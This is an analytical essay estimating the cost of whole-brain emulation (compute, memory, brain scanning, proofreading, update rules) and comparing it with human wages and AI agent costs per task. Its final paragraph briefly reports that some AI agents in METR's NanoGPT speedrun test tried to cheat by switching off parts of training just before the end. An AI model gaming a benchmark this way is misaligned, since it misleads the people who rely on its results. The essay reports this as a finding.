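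Memory has also long improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from the early 2000s, with El Capitan, and find that processing speed rose about 42,400-fold but memory only about 540-fold. They also cite figures showing that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. The roadmap's dates for affordable emulation are based on the price of arithmetic, so they would be too early if memory or communication turns out to be the limit.

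The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, roughly enough to hold djbinder's emulation without compression.

### How fast an emulation could run

Earlier writers often expected emulations to think much faster than people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses one that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, imagines a society in which the typical emulation runs about a thousand times as fast. Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons, but djbinder's central case has only 20,000 chips for 86 billion neurons, so each chip has to simulate 4.3 million neurons at every time step.

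djbinder expects a maximum of about five times real time. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, or 100 microseconds. An emulation running at N times real time therefore has 100/N microseconds to finish each step, including any communication between chips. With 345 operations per neuron, updating the neurons alone takes:

4.3 × 10^6 × 345 ÷ (1.3 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 11 microseconds

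At five times real time, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for the synapses and communication after the neurons are updated. At ten times real time, the limit is 10 microseconds, so the chips could not finish updating even the neurons.

The 11-microsecond estimate also assumes that every chip runs at its full theoretical speed and uses 16-bit numbers throughout. djbinder concedes that voltages close to the firing threshold need more precision. With 32-bit numbers, the neurons would take about 22 microseconds and the maximum would fall below five.

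Memory bandwidth could lower the maximum speed further. Suppose an H100's 80 gigabytes are full of synapse data and each synapse receives one spike a second. For every simulated second, the chip has to read all 80 gigabytes and write them back, a total of 160 gigabytes. The appendix assumes that scattered access achieves only 10% to 30% of the chip's peak bandwidth, or 300 to 900 gigabytes a second. The emulation could then run at about two to six times real time. If neurons averaged three spikes a second, which djbinder treats as the more conservative assumption, it could run at only 0.6 to 1.9 times real time. An emulation might therefore have to slow down whenever its brain became more active.

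Ten times as many chips could update the neurons in about one microsecond, at ten times the rent, but communication would then take up most of each step. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network of LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer. That is already longer than the one microsecond available for a whole step at a hundred times real time. At a thousand times real time, a step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only about 20 metres through optical fibre in that time, so it probably couldn't cross a hall with 20,000 chips before the step ended.

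Signals take time to travel along nerve fibres, which eases the communication problem a little because a spike often doesn't have to reach its target in the next step. In the simulation that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine, the average delay was about 76 steps. Their program sends urgent spikes first and sends the others while the processors are calculating, so most of the communication doesn't add to the running time. djbinder's requirement that all the chips synchronise at every step is therefore stricter than it needs to be. But some spikes had a delay of only one step, and better scheduling doesn't shorten the calculations.

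Running an emulation faster, up to its maximum speed, takes no extra memory, so the same chips could do up to five hours of work in an hour for the same rent. The cost of an emulation's work therefore depends almost as much on its achievable speed as on the number of chips.

### Simulations that researchers have run

Several teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but none of these simulations is an emulation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) described a model with 86 billion neurons, based on one author's brain scans. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that helped develop the Fugaku supercomputer, has presented a simulation of similar size. The simulation by Feng and colleagues has the most synapses, at 100 trillion.

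The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku is much smaller but far more detailed. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and GeekWire reported that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. The table also includes an older run that *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) uses for comparison, which was done on Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

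| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 seconds |
| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

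Feng and colleagues report that the main part of their run took about 48 minutes of computing, but they do not say how many seconds of brain activity it covered.

djbinder cites the simulation by Lu and colleagues as running at about 1/120 of real time. That is the speed when neurons fire 30 times a second. At 7 spikes a second, which is closer to a resting brain, it was 65 times slower than real time. Firing four times as often did not even double the computing time, so much of the work must have been the same however many spikes there were. Event-driven synapses would not remove that part.

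This simulation was also much easier than the one djbinder has in mind. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one-millisecond time steps and less than a third as many synapses, and it left out learning and the delays between neurons. With time steps that long, voltages were about 5% off after one simulated second, and the error grows over longer periods. Lu and colleagues accept this error because they reset the model against brain-scan data every 0.8 seconds, but an emulation would have no such data to correct it. An emulation on 20,000 H100s would have to run at least 65 times faster with ten times as many steps, and better chips would provide only part of that improvement.

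#### How much of the hardware does useful work

The two supercomputer runs used very little of their machines' arithmetic capacity. Feng and colleagues sustained 24 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak for the nodes they used. By its developers' estimate, the mouse cortex simulation reached 7.3 quadrillion FLOP/s, less than 2% of the capacity of its share of Fugaku. The processors spent much of the remaining time waiting for data.

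djbinder's estimate requires much better efficiency. At real time, updating the neurons takes 11 of the 100 microseconds available for each step, and that is with the chips at full speed. If a program used only 2% of their capacity, the neurons would take 550 microseconds and the emulation would run at less than a fifth of real time. Software written specifically for GPUs should do better than 2%, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so for detailed neurons across thousands of chips. This seems a more serious doubt about the 10,000 to 40,000 figure than the exact number of bytes per synapse.

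The memory estimate holds up better. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit their whole model. Together those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse, which is close to djbinder's figures. Most of this is ordinary server memory, which is cheaper but slower than GPU memory. An emulation could store its less active synapses there and need fewer GPUs, as long as the server memory could deliver each synapse's data in time.

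#### Size and realism

Feng and colleagues also developed a way to cut memory use to 22% of the original, but it would not work for an emulation. Their model draws its connections at random, following statistics from brain scans, and the connections never change. The program can therefore discard a synapse and recreate it from the same random seed when needed. In an emulation, the connections come from one person's brain and change as that person learns, so the computer has to store them.

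In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the work of Lu and colleagues, Wang and Aimone (2024) ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will now be the bigger challenge. The largest simulations have reached human size by giving up complexity. They use simple neurons, synapses that do not learn, and wiring that is not copied from any particular person's brain.

Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who worked on both the mouse simulation and the 2025 report, thinks a detailed model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But if computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of brain activity would take about six hours. Arkhipov also cautions that a model that runs on a supercomputer is not necessarily complete or accurate, and says a realistic one would require much more experimental data.

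### Neuromorphic hardware

Some engineers are trying to avoid the memory problem with neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain's. These chips typically keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. The Hala Point system, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Storing the synapses is still the main obstacle, because about 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 1,300 to provide 170 trillion synapses. IBM's older TrueNorth chip holds a million neurons and 256 million synapses, so matching that synapse count would take more than 600,000 chips.

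Neuromorphic chips also suit simple neurons better than detailed ones. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate in an event-driven way because their voltages change continuously, and that event-driven simulation saves less in large, densely connected networks where many neurons are firing. Lu and colleagues add that the brain's uneven long-range connections are difficult for such machines to handle. If simple neurons are enough for an emulation, neuromorphic hardware could make it considerably cheaper to run. If an emulation needs detailed neurons, engineers would have to design a different kind of chip, with few customers to share the cost.

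## What would it cost to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model?

Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace its wiring, let alone a human one, so every price for a human scan is an extrapolation. Estimates for the imaging alone run from about $4 billion to more than $700 billion. Researchers would also have to measure the update rules, which might cost $100 million or $10 billion, depending on how many measurements they need.

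### Imaging the tissue

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish details less than about 250 nanometres apart.

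Electron microscopes can show finer detail than light microscopes because they use a beam of electrons instead of light. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals to make the cell membranes stand out before they slice it. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included.

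A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how long 20 of these microscopes would need to scan it:

5 × 10^17 ÷ (20 × 2 × 10^8 per second) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 4 years

djbinder's essay describes this scan as if it had already happened, but it is only a projection. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, and current projects are aiming for ten. The projection may also be optimistic, since it uses the top of the speed range. Elsewhere in the same report, Zanichelli and colleagues say that a five-year scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes, which is about three times as much machine time.

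Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a sharper microscope. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly. After a 16-fold expansion in each direction, a detail 20 nanometres wide measures 320 nanometres, which a light microscope can resolve. A human brain expanded this much would fill almost five cubic metres. In a 2025 demonstration of the method, called LICONN, a team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. That is much slower than the best electron microscopes, but the standard light microscope the team used costs a few hundred thousand dollars, while an advanced electron microscope can cost as much as $10 million.

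Expansion microscopy also reveals more of the brain's chemistry than electron microscopy, which shows a synapse's shape but little about its molecules. Technicians can add glowing antibodies that stick to particular proteins, which shows what kinds of receptor a synapse has. An emulation may need that information, and because scanning destroys the brain, a team that failed to stain for an important protein could not do so later. Staining for more proteins takes more rounds of imaging, and the cost rises roughly in proportion.

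### Tracing and proofreading

The software that traces neurons from image to image must make very few errors. At 20 nanometres per image, an axon one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. People correct these errors by hand, a step called proofreading.

Proofreading is manageable for a fly. The male fruit fly map released in September 2026 contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and branch more, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading only the nearby branches of one mouse pyramidal cell, a common neuron in the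 cortex, takes about 40 hours.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of mapping a complete mouse connectome with electron microscopy. Schons gives its figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) also lists $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace them automatically. Proofreading therefore accounts for roughly 86% to 95% of the total.

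Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse connectome would take about 100,000 person-years. That is about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, so the average neuron would have to be far easier to proofread than a pyramidal cell. If every neuron took 40 hours, proofreading would take 1.4 million person-years.

#### Automated tracing

Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of the proofreading. It generates many ways of joining neuron fragments, and a second model, which processes a larger area, tests whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. The developers trained the second model on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality electron microscope images, but it is not yet known whether the tool does as well on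 other kinds of data.

Schons puts the new speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that is per hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, which a large project could afford. But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume and would take nearly nine million person-years. Even at $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreaders, this would cost about $180 billion. Mapping a human connectome therefore requires software that makes almost no mistakes, or another way to catch them.

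#### Molecular barcoding

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its PRISM method, harmless viruses carry genes into the neurons, and each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins that serves as its barcode. Technicians expand the tissue and stain for one group of proteins after another. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. If the tracing software loses an axon at a damaged section, it can look for the same barcode on the other side.

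E11 Bio tested PRISM on about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. However, the test covered only about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. The viruses also have to reach almost every neuron, but one of the better viruses that doctors could inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells.

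Barcoding would be especially awkward for emulating a particular person. Only living neurons can make the marker proteins, so the person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. Already preserved brains could not have barcodes.

Payne, who works at E11 Bio, predicted in December 2024 that these methods would make a mouse connectome 100 times cheaper within five years. Schons thinks a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million, but later in the same essay estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Either figure would be far below Wellcome's estimate. But these are forecasts, and as of December 2026 nobody has completed a mouse connectome by any method.

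### What a dollar a neuron would mean

The first connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent connectomes of zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. A chart in the summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
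|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

The past trend doesn't make a cost of $1 per neuron by 2030 look likely. The cost fell about 165-fold in four decades and would have to fall another 100-fold in a few years. The $100 figure also comes from small animals. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

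### From a mouse scan to a human scan

djbinder starts with the projected mouse scan, which would take 80 microscope-years (20 machines for four years). Multiplying by 2,400 for the larger volume gives about 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain, at a cost of roughly $100 billion. This looks low. If Wellcome's imaging budget for a mouse rose in proportion to volume, a human scan would cost $480–720 billion.

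djbinder's cheaper estimate uses expansion microscopy. At the speed of the LICONN demonstration, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast, but its images are too coarse for tracing densely packed neurons. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost up to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $4 billion and could finish in a year. A slower scan could reuse a smaller number of microscopes and spend less on them.

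The $4 billion is mainly the price of microscopes that do not yet exist. The scan would also need 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue, and djbinder estimates that a year of cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion even after compressing the images 100-fold. Scaled down by brain volume, $4 billion for a human would be less than $2 million for imaging a mouse. The most optimistic figure Payne cites for a mouse connectome, once the methods and microscopes are paid for, is $10 million, which scales up to $24 billion for a human.

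Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, and puts each later one at tens of billions. He uses today's prices for microscopes and storage but assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading. A complete connectome for tens of billions of dollars therefore seems plausible if the new methods work at full scale. The $4 billion figure is better read as a target for imaging costs than as the price of a connectome.

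### Why a connectome does not run by itself

A connectome does not give the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives or the electrical properties of each neuron, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). A modeller has to guess these values, take them from earlier experiments or fit them to recordings.

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* for 40 years but still cannot emulate the worm faithfully, partly because they have too few recordings to fit a model to. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings too quickly for the software to follow.

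In living mammals, most neurons lie too deep to observe with a microscope. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, all near the surface, and measure each one only twice a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole human brain would require collecting 17 trillion data points a second. Researchers would instead have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which can be studied in dead tissue. They would first have to learn the rules for doing this from smaller animals or from cells in a dish.

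### The price of the update rules

djbinder has estimated what it would cost to learn the rules from cells in a dish. For each measurement, a laboratory grows a neuron of a known type from stem cells, which takes one to three months. It then stimulates the neuron in a chosen chemical environment, waits for a set time, preserves the cell and examines its molecules under a microscope. This kills the neuron, so each measurement captures only one moment. At a large scale, djbinder puts the marginal cost at $30 to $100 per measurement.

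| Measurements | Microscopes | Cell-culture systems | Total cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 60 | 5 | About $100 million |
| 10^7 | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 10^8 | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |

Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. djbinder suggests that a million might be enough if researchers can study each type of neuron separately, but that they might need 100 million or more if the rules depend heavily on context. With 1,000 types of neuron, ten kinds of stimulus, ten chemical environments and ten waiting times, a million measurements would cover each combination only once.

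Researchers could instead simulate the molecules inside a small part of a neuron. A simulation can show a change from start to finish rather than at one moment, so they might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than laboratory measurements. But djbinder estimates that each simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million with current methods, even on GPUs. Laboratory measurements are cheaper for now, though better algorithms could change that.

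Researchers would probably have to pay for most of this work only once. People's neurons run on much the same molecular machinery, and djbinder argues that most of what distinguishes one person from another is in the wiring. Every new person would need a new scan, but the same rules could serve for all of them, with some adjustments. (How far copying spreads these costs is a separate question.)

The adjustments might still matter. A single amino acid change in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think, and common drugs alter memory and emotion without rewiring the brain. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on a drug that never wears off. To copy someone accurately, a laboratory might therefore have to repeat some of the experiments on neurons with that person's genes. Rules from young neurons in a dish also might not hold in an adult brain.

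### How far wiring goes in a fruit fly

The fruit fly is the best test of how much wiring can do without detailed update rules. In the 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. According to Mineault, the researchers set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count from the connectome, signed for excitation or inhibition, by a single constant that they found by trial and error. Even with these simplifications, the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming.

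The new male map is the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck. The nerve cord, like the human spinal cord, carries commands to the muscles, so a modeller can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs and use it to move a simulated body. The map also shows that small differences in wiring can change behaviour. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are either absent from females or take a different form in them. These neurons form hubs that redirect sensory information, so males and females respond differently to the same stimulus.

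After the map's release, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not show a complete loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber, a video game in which players slice blocks in time to music, had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers attached a flexible trained network to the connectome, or trained the connectome itself. Mineault called the wiring in those cases "beside the point" because the training could have produced the skill.

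One way to check would be to shuffle the connections at random and repeat the training. If the fly then played just as well, its real wiring would not explain its skill. The same check would be useful for the embodied fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026. Its walking and grooming are evidence for the connectome only to the extent that they come from the wiring rather than from software that controls the body.

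Mineault considers a complete sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome an unsolved research problem, and says that nobody has uploaded a fly. Flies are also an easy case, because their brains are wired very similarly from one fly to the next and that wiring determines much of what they do. Learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex, so a method that works in a fly using its wiring and a few guessed values could fail in a mouse.

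### A budget for the whole project

Schons estimates the cost of the whole process, from collecting the data to building a working model. An emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, would cost about $100 million. If that succeeded, the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion, and the first human one tens of billions, by the late 2040s. Schons calls these budgets optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, which would put a human emulation in the hundreds of billions. The date could also be 20 to 50 years later.

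The human budget is hard to reconcile with Schons's own estimate of about $100 billion for the first human connectome, which is only one part of an emulation. That estimate uses today's prices, and scanning could become much cheaper by the 2040s. If it doesn't, the scan alone would exceed the budget.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, combining data from many brains, and the budget does not cover preserving anyone's memories or personality. Combining data makes the work easier because researchers can fill gaps in the data from one brain with measurements from another. But the connections that hold a particular person's memories exist only in that person's brain, so researchers who wanted to copy someone they trusted would need a nearly complete scan of that person, and would have only one chance to get it.

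## What does an hour of work cost from an emulation, a person and an AI model?

In djbinder's central case, running an emulation for an hour would cost about $40,000, while a senior professional costs about $200. The cost of the same amount of work from an AI model varies much more. For research tasks that would take a skilled person about three hours, it is probably $65 to $200 per hour of human work replaced, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the results. For simpler tasks, it can be a few dollars or less.

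These are marginal costs. They leave out the scan and the update rules for the emulation, and the training of the AI model.

### Counting human-equivalent hours

We can time a person or a real-time emulation with a clock, but we have to estimate how many human-equivalent hours of work an AI model does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates each task by the time a human expert needs, and notes that AI agents are typically several times faster. Some of the human times are estimates. They also depend on which human the tester has in mind, since an employee who knows a company's software will finish sooner than a newcomer.

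There are three common ways to compare costs:

- Cost per finished task is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it is easy to leave out the attempts that failed and the hours someone spent checking.
- Cost per word or token is easy to look up. It doesn't show how many tokens a task takes or whether the result is any good.
- The number of workers per chip doesn't depend on prices, which include profit margins and change quickly. But it requires a decision about what counts as one AI worker.

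djbinder makes a comparison of each kind, and the results range from 40 to about a million times in AI's or people's favour. Most of that spread comes from the choice of measure.

### An emulation against a person

djbinder starts with a rent of $40,000 an hour and assumes that the emulation runs at between one and five times real time. An hour of its work then costs $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 wage.

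The figure of 40 times depends on reaching the top speed, which nobody has come close to in a simulation of this size. It also uses only the central hardware estimate. The optimistic and pessimistic cases from djbinder give a rent of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and widen the range to between 20 and 400 times.

A wage of $200 an hour is a generous benchmark, since it comes to $400,000 for a 2,000-hour year. A real-time emulation working the same hours would have to do work worth $80 million a year to cover its rent. A few people's work may be worth that much, but their employers would usually find it cheaper to keep paying them than to rent their emulations.

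The comparison also assumes that the emulation works during every rented hour. If it worked eight hours a day and rested or slept for the other sixteen, as many people do, each hour of work would cost three hours of rent, or $120,000. Its operator could avoid some of this cost by pausing it between tasks, but the emulation would probably still need to sleep.

### The price of a memo

djbinder's largest ratio is for writing a 2,000-word memo, or about 3,000 tokens. djbinder puts the 2026 price of leading models at $10 to $30 per million output tokens, so the memo would cost 3 to 9 cents. If an emulation took three hours to write it, the rent would be $120,000, or one to four million times as much.

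This comparison counts only the tokens in the finished memo. Customers also pay for the tokens that current models generate while they reason, search for information and revise. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reports that leading models use more than 100,000 output tokens on a single task in the AA-Briefcase benchmark. At $30 per million, 100,000 tokens cost $3, and the emulation would be only 40,000 times as expensive. Charges for the text a model reads would reduce the ratio further.

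Checking matters much more than either. If a professional on $200 an hour spends half an hour reading the memo and verifying its claims, the total is $103, of which $100 is for the professional's time. The emulation is then about 1,200 times as expensive. An emulation's memo might need the same check, but that would add less than 0.1% to its $120,000 cost.

djbinder's ratio of a million is therefore reasonable for the price of text. For the price of a memo that someone can rely on, a ratio in the thousands is more realistic.

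### How many AI workers would fit on the same chips?

djbinder also asks what else the 20,000 H100s could do. A leading AI model takes 8 to 16 of them, so the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips or more, the number would fall to about 200.

One copy of a model can serve many users at once through batching, in which the chips read the parameters from memory once and apply them to tokens from many conversations. As a result, 20,000 chips could support many more conversations than copies of the model. However, a conversation can replace a worker only if the model can do the job.

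Counting operations gives another estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is well behind the best current models but has a published design. It has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Each of those takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

2 × 3.7 × 10^10 = 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token

djbinder's central emulation needs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The same amount of arithmetic would produce:

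6 × 10^17 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 8 million tokens per second

The computing power needed for one emulation could instead run about 160,000 conversations with an AI model at 50 tokens a second each. Correcting djbinder's double-counting of the benefit from 16-bit numbers would raise the emulation's requirement to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and double the number of conversations. Using a model with ten times as many active parameters would reduce the number of conversations tenfold.

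The real number probably lies between 2,500 and 160,000. The calculation assumes that the chips spend all their time on arithmetic, but when they generate text they often wait for data from memory. It also leaves out the extra operations long conversations require. On the other hand, language models can use the H100's tensor cores, which do arithmetic about 15 times as fast as the circuits a brain simulation would use.

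Memory is the tighter limit for an emulation, which needs about 3,000 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The emulation takes up 2 petabytes, while DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 0.7 terabytes if each parameter is one byte. Many conversations can share the same stored parameters, although each needs some memory of its own. Emulations of two different people would have few synapses in common, so each would need its own 2 petabytes.

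### What a finished task costs in late 2026

Some of the most useful data on finished tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. These are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures for October:

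- Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. In March they had completed 23%.
- On tasks of four to eight hours they completed 35%, up from 13%.
- The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.
- Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, since many researchers run several at once.

The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, more than the $1,600 that eight hours of the researcher's own time would cost at $200 an hour. Renting an emulation for $2,400 would provide less than four minutes of work.

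Dividing $2,400 by 45.6 hours of running time gives about $53 per agent-hour. That is probably too low, because it divides a median by an average, and the heaviest users raise the average running time but not the median spending. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these users use up to $23,000 a day. But list prices include OpenAI's profit margin, while the emulation's $40,000 covers only chip rent.

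The figures also go out of date quickly. An earlier OpenAI report put the median researcher's usage at just over $600 a day in mid-August, so spending roughly quadrupled in about two months. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a similar rate of growth. Most of this growth reflects greater use, so it doesn't mean the cost of each task quadrupled.

#### Adding failures and checking

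An agent-hour is not a human-equivalent hour. To convert one to the other, let a be the cost of the agent's attempt, c the hours a person spends checking it, w that person's hourly wage, p the probability of success and h the hours the task would take a person. If the agent tries again after each failure, with the same chance of success every time, the cost per human-equivalent hour is

(a + wc) ÷ (p × h)

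Retrying won't help if the task is beyond the agent's ability. If a person does the task after one failed attempt, the cost is instead

(a + wc + (1 − p)wh) ÷ h

Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and an agent works on it for one hour at $53. A person paid $200 an hour then spends half an hour checking the result. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, the first formula gives about $110 ($153 ÷ 1.38) and the second gives about $160. The table changes one assumption at a time.

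| Assumption | Cost per human-equivalent hour if the agent retries | Cost if a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $110 | $160 |
| The agent works for three hours | $190 | $195 |
| Checking takes an hour | $185 | $190 |
| The agent succeeds 79% of the time | $65 | $95 |
| The agent succeeds 25% of the time | $205 | $200 |

Tripling the price of an agent-hour would have the same effect as tripling the time the agent works. The last two success rates are also from OpenAI. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. OpenAI did not measure those rates specifically on three-hour tasks, so the table uses them only to show how much the type of work matters.

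For difficult research tasks, an AI model may be only slightly cheaper than a person, or no cheaper at all. Paying a person to check the work is the largest expense in most of these cases. Without that checking, the starting case would cost about $38. Better models would therefore save money mainly by needing less supervision.

An emulation costs about 200 times as much as the person in every row. Using an emulation whenever the AI model fails would also cancel any saving from trying the model first. In the starting case, the average cost would be more than $21,000 per human-equivalent hour.

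#### How reliable are the success rates?

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices changed during the year, so the rise from 23% to 46% could reflect better delegation as well as better models. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may take the longest to check.

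According to the same report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. The token bill doesn't include the paid time each intervention takes or the interruption to other work.

Some evidence suggests that researchers think the agents are worth the money. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. The choice was hypothetical, and giving up colleagues would be harder in practice.

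#### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

On METR's test tasks, the tokens an AI model uses in a successful attempt have typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge for the same task. This figure is for tasks near the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio did not rise as models progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours. The data cover models up to early 2026 and exclude the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work.

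The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic. He argues that the cost of reaching peak performance may be growing exponentially, and that if it grows faster than the length of the tasks, the best AI systems will become less competitive with people. By his calculation, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its time horizon, the longest it could do with the required reliability, and GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

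Ord's figures are probably too high. He divides the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon, but that budget also has to cover successes on much longer tasks, which raise the measured horizon too. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Even if o3 does cost $350 an hour, as Ord estimates, that is less than 1% of the hourly rent for djbinder's central emulation.

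#### Where people are still cheaper

People can still be cheaper than AI agents on problems that others have already worked on for a long time. METR (2026) tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

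METR then gave agents a version that people had already optimised heavily and measured their progress as they spent more money. It calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each agent, the budget at which a person would have made the same progress. The agent is cheaper than a person only below that budget. The estimates ranged from zero to about $3,000.

The best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Two older models made no real progress. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end, so someone had to check their improvements before accepting them.

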